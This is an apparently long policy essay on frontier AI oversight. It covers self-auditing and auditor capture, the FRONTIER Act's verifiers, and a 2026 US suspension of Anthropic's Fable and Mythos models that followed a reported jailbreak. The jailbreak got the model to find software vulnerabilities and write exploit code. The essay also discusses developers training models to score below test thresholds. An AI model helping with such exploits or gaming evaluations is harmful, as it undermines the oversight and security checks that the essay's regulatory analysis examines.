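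Safety advocates have long requested outside audits and board oversight. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They gain public credit and the first chance to define a good audit. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, so the companies' standards could become the starting point for a statute.

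That is a clear example of agenda-setting but weak evidence of capture. The Senate's talks on a binding law had stalled by the day the accord was signed, so the accord probably did not cause the stall. A better test of capture will be possible if Congress takes up the companies' standards. Congress could then ask each company which dangerous models its preferred standard would have caught, and compare the answers with those of testers who do not work for any of the companies.

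### When companies measured their own risk

Banking offers some of the best evidence on what happens when a company's own measurements determine its legal duties. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany adopted in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky each loan was. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. For example, a $1 million loan with a risk weight of 100% required $80,000 in capital at the standard 8% rate, but only $48,000 if the bank's model produced a weight of 60%.

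Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). German banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules within the same bank. In a 2016 version of the study, they found that banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new rules defaulted more often than loans under the old ones, although the models gave them lower risk weights.

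The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated to the regulator, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk and that the low estimates were not honest mistakes. Banks that had more to gain from understating risk also understated it more.

An AI developer that runs the test for its own trigger has a similar incentive. The banks' regulators could eventually compare the estimates with actual defaults, but an AI regulator cannot wait for catastrophes to find out whether a developer's tests understated its model's capabilities, so it would have to repeat some of them. If a developer reports that its model completes 10% of network attacks and outside testers get 40% with the same computing budget, the regulator learns that the model is more capable than reported and that the developer's other results may be unreliable.

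Aviation has a different problem, which is that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to the company, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

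A House committee's 2020 investigation cited a Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees with delegated powers perceived undue pressure. Those employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. Boeing had also withheld important information about the software from the FAA, so officials might have missed the danger even if they had delegated less. Manufacturers have certified many safe aircraft under delegation, so one failure does not show that delegation is always wrong. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the work.

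### The auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors avoid Boeing's difficulty because the company they audit does not employ them. But if that company chooses and pays them, they may still want to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

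Factories in Gujarat already had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the regulator certified those auditors. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. For those factories:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning
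- in the second year, auditors whose measurements were more accurate earned more

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit.

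Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the rules, rather than the auditors' character, caused the difference. Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. A second engineer who measures the same chimney should also get roughly the same answer, but an AI audit is harder to check because two competent testers might disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The conflict of interest is the same, though, and certifying the auditors did not remove it in Gujarat.

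### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers compare

The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large developer to "retain" its own auditor, and a very large one to also retain the licensed verifier that judges its safeguards. The developer therefore chooses who checks it, and presumably pays them, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

To protect the auditor's independence, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The section on verifiers has no such rules, although their judgement matters more. It leaves conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department's regulations, which must cover the verifiers' funding and ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry. The bill does not set a minimum length for a verifier's contract, so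 a developer could apparently replace a verifier after a critical report.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose a verifier finds a serious weakness in the safeguards on the network attacker. Let q be the chance that the developer replaces it for reporting the weakness, and V the future fees it would lose. Let r be the chance that someone discovers the truth if it stays silent, and L the cost of losing its licence. A verifier that cares only about money reports the weakness when:

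r × L > q × V

If a verifier's contract is worth $60 million over three years, the developer would replace a critical verifier half the time, and losing its licence would cost the verifier $150 million, then the chance of discovery, r, has to exceed 20% to deter the verifier from being too lenient. If the government assigns the verifier for a fixed term, the chance of being replaced for criticism, q, falls to zero, and even a small r is enough. Repeat tests raise r. Verifiers also care about their reputations, and some are non-profits founded to make AI safer, so these figures probably exaggerate the temptation.

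The bill does include parts of the Gujarat design. A verifier must send its report to the department and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot officially see it first and ask for changes. The department may also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If Congress required these extra assessments at random and assigned them to a different verifier, they would resemble the repeat measurements of factory pollution in Gujarat.

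**Loss of licence** is the main penalty for a bad verifier, since the section sets fines only for developers. The department must revoke the licence if the verifier is no longer independent, departs seriously from its approved methods, or lets them become obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier reported the weakness and the developer failed to fix it. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses, but it may also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, which would make the serious ones hard for officials to find.

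The threat would be weaker in a small market. If only three verifiers served the whole industry, the department might hesitate to close one, because its clients would have nowhere else to go. The bill would at least warn Congress of this problem by asking the Government Accountability Office to report each year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

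**Immunity from lawsuits** removes another source of pressure. If a catastrophic risk from a model materialises, people can sue the licensed verifier that assessed the model only for a death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The person suing must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and cannot demand the verifier's documents until the judge has considered any request to dismiss the case.

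Suppose the verifier knowingly approves useless safeguards, and the network attacker then destroys the records of 120 hospitals. The hospitals could not recover their $1.2 billion from the verifier, because the exception does not cover property or financial losses. The family of a patient who died could sue, but would have to meet the higher standard of proof.

Some protection from liability is justified, because a small non-profit verifier could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Without it, perhaps nobody would apply for a licence. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability for gross carelessness at, for example, five years of its fees from the developer. A verifier could probably insure against a loss of that size, and the insurer would have its own reason to check the verifier's work.

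Random assignment would be harder with five or six developers than with 473 factories. A verifier may need months to understand a company's systems, and each new verifier is another place from which someone could steal a model's weights. Terms of two or three years would limit both problems. If a verifier had a conflict of interest with one developer, the department could exclude that pairing before drawing lots. Developers could pay into a common fund, with contributions based on their spending, and the department could pay the verifiers from it.

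### Whether government should check first

All these safeguards assume that suitable verifiers exist. ARI argues that an independent private market for checking AI developers has not yet developed, so the government must initially do the work itself. It could gradually hand the work to approved private organisations as the market matures, but would always keep the authority to act if they failed.

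The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports this argument. A very large developer does not have to hire a verifier until the department has licensed one with room for a client, and the developer may then have up to a year to do so. If nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. A strict independence rule makes this more likely, because many people able to assess frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A loose rule would produce verifiers sooner but defeat the purpose of having them.

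The main reply is that the government lacks the expertise. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid depending entirely on the government's technical knowledge, capacity and speed. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. He also warns that leaving all the knowledge with private actors creates the conditions for regulatory capture. The shortage is therefore a reason to build expertise in government as well as to hire outsiders.

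Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can test frontier models, since it built the 32-step network attack and ran it on Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. But a verifier must also judge a company's security, management and monitoring, and the AI Security Institute's network tests provide little evidence about whether a government team could do that well.

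Brundage and colleagues would keep the auditors private but add a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They share ARI's concern about independence and disagree mainly over who should do the first few years of inspections.

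Congress could settle that with a deadline. If no qualified verifier was available a year after the law passed, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would carry out the first assessments, with contractors for the subjects it could not cover. It would publish its methods, apart from secret test material, so that private verifiers could learn from them. One bill would give the centre $100 million a year, which is $20 million for each of five developers if the centre spent it on nothing else. Once private verifiers took over, the centre would need to keep enough testers to repeat some of the verifiers' work.

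## Guarding the trigger against the government that applies it

Government capture occurs when officeholders use a regulatory power for political or private ends outside its purpose. A President with the power to suspend models might have a critic's model suspended, let a friend's model through, or stop applying the trigger altogether. In 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models although no federal law set a capability trigger, so drafters can test their safeguards against those cases.

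### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 2 June executive order that set up the voluntary reviews, contains a kind of capability trigger. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and choose the threshold at which a model is covered. They also had to design a scheme through which developers could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

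The condition is therefore a score on a secret test, and a developer whose model meets it is invited to cooperate. The government may have the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

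Section 3 of the order, which creates the scheme, ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the disclaimer.

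### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times and based on a copy of the letter, describes its terms. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it switched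 both models off for everyone.

The letter cited legal powers but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic later said the concern came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit, and all eight could.

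If those tests were sound, switching Fable off took away only what an attacker could get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. A minor jailbreak can also be an early sign of a more serious one.

The government gave its reasons later and piecemeal. A senior official claimed that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's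 Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the centre had assessed the danger before 12 June, publishing even a redacted version of its assessment would have helped the government's case considerably.

The government may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a report that officials feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might copy it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company. Such a fear would fit the government's legal grounds better than the jailbreak does.

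The suspension ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos because "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, for vetted users. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. On 30 June a further letter removed the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Fable returned the next day.

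### The legal basis for the suspension

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose them on one company through an "is-informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly, for example to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

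Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground a factual basis.

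Both grounds are open to challenge. The department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not count remote use of software on an American server as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian engineer in California.

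The 2018 Act also provides for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify emerging technologies. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was comparing it with licence applications, which other departments help review. A challenger could reply that the department may use interim controls only on technologies that the Act's process has identified.

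On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule and gave the department a good argument that there was nothing left to decide. The 2018 Act also exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its reasoning was poor.

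### Whether this was licensing

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned an open release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had limited the launch "at the request of the US government". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to licensing without a statute. Officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. The government called the scheme voluntary, but every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler seemed to confirm the threat in July, when he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

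The administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in early August and did not publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Conner's description fits the pressure on developers better than it fits their legal position. The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement, but only on that company, for foreign access, and for 18 days. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request, although it might then have received a similar letter. One order and one request are also weak evidence of a settled system. Still, a licensing law can let a company appeal if it is refused a licence, whereas OpenAI had no decision to appeal because it had only accepted a request.

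Courts sometimes treat informal pressure as a real restriction. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices that certain titles were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission could not ban a book itself. A developer could use that precedent only if a court accepted that releasing a model is speech.

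It helps to separate Conner's evidence from his fears, since he raises several abuses as possibilities.

| Claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Commerce suspended foreign access without giving its reasons in the letter | Bloomberg saw the letter, and Anthropic gave the same account |
| Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI and Altman said so publicly |
| Officials approved the later broad launch | A report by Axios |
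| A China-linked group had reached Mythos | One unnamed source; Anthropic says officials never raised it |
| The government was punishing Anthropic | An inference from an earlier dispute |
| Officials might give one political party early access, favour a company in which the President has invested, or demand political changes to a model | Hypothetical |

The suspicion of punishment is reasonable. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security after a dispute over a contract for classified work. They told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying those actions as "slim".

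Other evidence points towards a real security concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). The government also asked a competitor to limit its release. Conner himself accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Without written reasons from 12 June, outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

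### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good grounds for acting quickly. A public rulemaking takes months, and in that time people can misuse an available model or train a copy on its answers. Announcing how a jailbreak works would also help criminals who had not found it. A published cyber benchmark would give developers something to train for and might reveal to foreign spies what the NSA can do.

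These arguments support hiding the jailbreak and the test questions from the public, but not hiding the jailbreak from Anthropic, which needed the details to fix it. They also don't justify keeping companies and hospitals from knowing how to become a trusted partner or how long a review can last. The need for speed justifies issuing an order before a hearing, but not one that lasts "until further notice".

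Export law offers a more open method. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department knows which abilities worry it, it could publish a control in a temporary category for newly restricted items. Every developer would face the same rule. The department might not have been able to write that rule in one evening, but it could have sent the letter first and replaced it with the rule within a few weeks.

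The NSA director's role has a similar weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. Staff at these centres can work with classified material, so the benchmark could stay secret.

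Published criteria would also help with jailbreaks. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale with four measures: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score fairly high on ease of use, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to fix flaws in software. With such a scale, officials could have disputed each score. Instead, nobody outside the government knew what level of danger had led to the suspension, or whether GPT-5.5 had reached it too.

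### The same 18 days under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June and the Secretary had used a provisional order instead of the letter, the U.S. House text would have changed much of the process.

| | What happened | Under section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | None in the letter | A preliminary basis, the activity that creates the danger, and any action that would remove it |
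| Response beforehand | Disputed | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time |
| Evidence | Verbal at first, according to Anthropic | At a hearing, all the information the Secretary relied on |
| Congress | A private letter | Copies to four committees by 15 June |
| Latest end date | None | 27 July, without a final order |
| Ordinary court challenge | Available at once, but on narrow grounds | Only after a final order |

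The company could also have asked the Secretary to lift the order and received an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have had to claim an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been hard to defend if eight other models could write the same exploit.

But the Act would not have guaranteed review by a court. An ordinary challenge has to wait for a final order, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid a challenge could leave the provisional order in place until day 18 and then lift it. Suing after that date would not help the developer either, because there would still be no final order.

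Short suspensions are therefore the easiest to abuse, and in this industry even a short one can do real damage. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the fourteenth day of Fable's absence. Nobody has shown that officials timed anything to help OpenAI, but a future official could time a suspension to coincide with a rival's launch and withdraw it before any court got involved.

Under the five-day limit suggested earlier, an order would lapse unless a judge extended it, so the Fable case would have gone before a judge by 17 June. Congress could also let a developer ask for a ruling within 60 days of an order's end. The ruling would come too late to restore the lost sales, but an official who expected a judge to examine the evidence would have more reason to collect some before issuing an order.

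Another gap in the Act is that the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. If a provisional order lapsed, the congressional committees would hear about it, but the public might not.

Conner wants Congress to be able to override a restriction as well. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, so an override would need a veto-proof majority whenever the President supported the suspension. Congress would have more influence if long suspensions ended after, say, 180 days unless it passed a law to continue them, because it could then end one by doing nothing. But a divided Congress might let a justified suspension lapse.

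### How another stated reason avoids the Act

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to stop officials from bypassing these protections. If an official restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk by any route other than section 8, the restriction is unenforceable and the developer can sue immediately.

The clause applies only if officials act "in whole or in substantial part" on that ground. The letter to Anthropic cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, and did not mention catastrophe. A future Secretary could send the same letter after the FRONTIER Act became law and argue that the clause did not apply. The developer would then face an order with no end date, no hearing and no duty to tell Congress.

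A judge can sometimes look behind the official reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the department said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found this reason contrived and sent the decision back, because internal documents showed that officials had wanted the question first and looked for a justification later. A developer with only a two-page letter would find it much harder to prove that the official reason was contrived. A real security concern may also have several parts, and a judge would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial" one.

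Congress could base the clause on an order's effect. Section 8's protections might apply to any federal order, under any law, that foreseeably withdraws a frontier model from most of its American users because of what the model can do. The clause would not cover ordinary controls on sales to particular countries or buyers.

Developers could also exploit this wording. The Anthropic letter restricted only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because the company could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that avoided checking its users' identities could turn almost any narrow order into a general shutdown, which would then fall under the slower rules. The law could reduce this problem by requiring large developers to be able to restrict access by country and customer within a day or two. Restricting access by nationality is harder, because a person's location does not reveal it,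 and checking every user's passport would seriously intrude on privacy.

### An agency the President cannot direct

Some laws try to keep politics out of regulation by giving decisions to an independent commission. Its members serve fixed terms, and the President can dismiss them only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

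*Trump v. Slaughter* challenged the rule that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. In March 2025 Trump dismissed one member, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of the causes the law allows. The Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect in September 2025 while it considered the case, and at the December hearing most justices seemed sympathetic to the President. A licensing law should therefore be written to work even if the President can dismiss the regulator at will.

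The FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for an independent decision-maker. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security before making a finding, but can ignore the advice, and also appoints the Under Secretary. Requiring both to sign the finding would catch some mistakes, but it would be weak protection against a President who could dismiss either of them.

Congress can also limit the decision itself, and those limits still work when the President can replace the person who makes it. It could require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to attach a signed technical assessment to each final order, including any disagreement among its staff. It could require that long suspensions be approved by federal judges, whom no President can dismiss. A bipartisan commission would help even if the President could dismiss its members, because firing a member attracts more attention than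 telling a subordinate what to write.

### Switching the trigger off

An official can also misuse a trigger by cancelling it. Climate law has the clearest example, because many of its rules depended on one official finding.

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set standards for new vehicles if it judges that their emissions contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants and that the agency could not use reasons unrelated to the statute to avoid deciding whether they endanger the public. That December, EPA staff emailed the White House a draft concluding that the gases were dangerous, but officials there declined to open the email. The agency did not make the endangerment finding until December 2009, under a new President.

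In February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency relied mainly on a new reading of the law, under which this part of the Act does not cover global climate change, so it did not need to prove that the gases were harmless. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington within days. After *Loper Bright*, the judges have to decide for themselves which reading of the Act is best.

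An AI law could fail in the same way if all its duties depended on a finding that "frontier models may pose catastrophic risk". One official could withdraw the finding and end the requirements for safety frameworks, audits and incident reports all at once. The FRONTIER Act is safer in this respect because Congress would set the compute threshold that triggers most duties. An official could raise the threshold, but only through a slow public process.

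The June order has far less protection. The EPA had to publish its proposal, take comments and defend the repeal in court, and the process took more than six months. The NSA director could release a favoured company from review by raising a classified threshold without telling the public. Secrecy therefore makes it easier to spare a company as well as to single one out, and a spared company has no reason to complain.

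A refusal to act is also harder to challenge in court than an order. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A suspended developer can show what it has lost, but a hospital that fears the network-attacking model might have to wait for an attack before a court would hear its case. Congress could let state attorneys general sue when the Secretary misses a deadline or ignores a verifier's warning, although courts might still refuse to choose a remedy.

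### When one protection weakens another

Many limits on officials also help companies that want to avoid oversight.

| Safeguard | How it restrains officials | How a company could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a chance to fix the problem | Prevents surprise suspensions | Keeps selling a dangerous model in the meantime |
| Published tests | Lets outsiders compare decisions | Trains the model to score below the threshold |
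| A judge's approval | Stops orders without evidence | Overwhelms the judge with its own experts |
| One exclusive legal route | Prevents a search for a looser law | Has only one official to win over |
| Thresholds that officials can only raise | Prevents sudden extension to small companies | Lobbies for an increase that officials may be unable to reverse |
| Written reasons for acting or refusing | Exposes weak or political reasons | Gains little |

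The most difficult question is whether section 8 should be the only way to suspend a model. If several agencies can suspend one, a President who wants to punish a company can choose the agency with the fewest rules, but if only one can, the industry can avoid suspensions by persuading that agency not to act. Congress could keep section 8 as the only route but let a second official, such as the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, refer a danger to a judge when the Secretary has done nothing for ten days. Companies would then have to influence two agencies, and neither agency could impose a long suspension by itself.

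Outside assessors have a similar problem because of who funds them. Private verifiers depend on the developers who pay them. The federally funded centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends don't depend on developers, but they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, which was fighting Anthropic in court. For a disputed model, Congress could require one assessment from each kind of body. If the two assessments differed, a judge would at least know which results to examine.

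A written record seems to be the only safeguard that protects against both unjustified restrictions and unjustified approvals with little burden. Congress could require the government to log every order and informal request to delay or limit a model, with the date, the reason and the official responsible. The government would also log each decision to let a covered model through. Congressional committees could see the entries within three days, and the public a year later, except for details that would help an attacker. The log would have included the request to OpenAI, which no licensing or emergency procedure would have recorded because OpenAI agreed to it.
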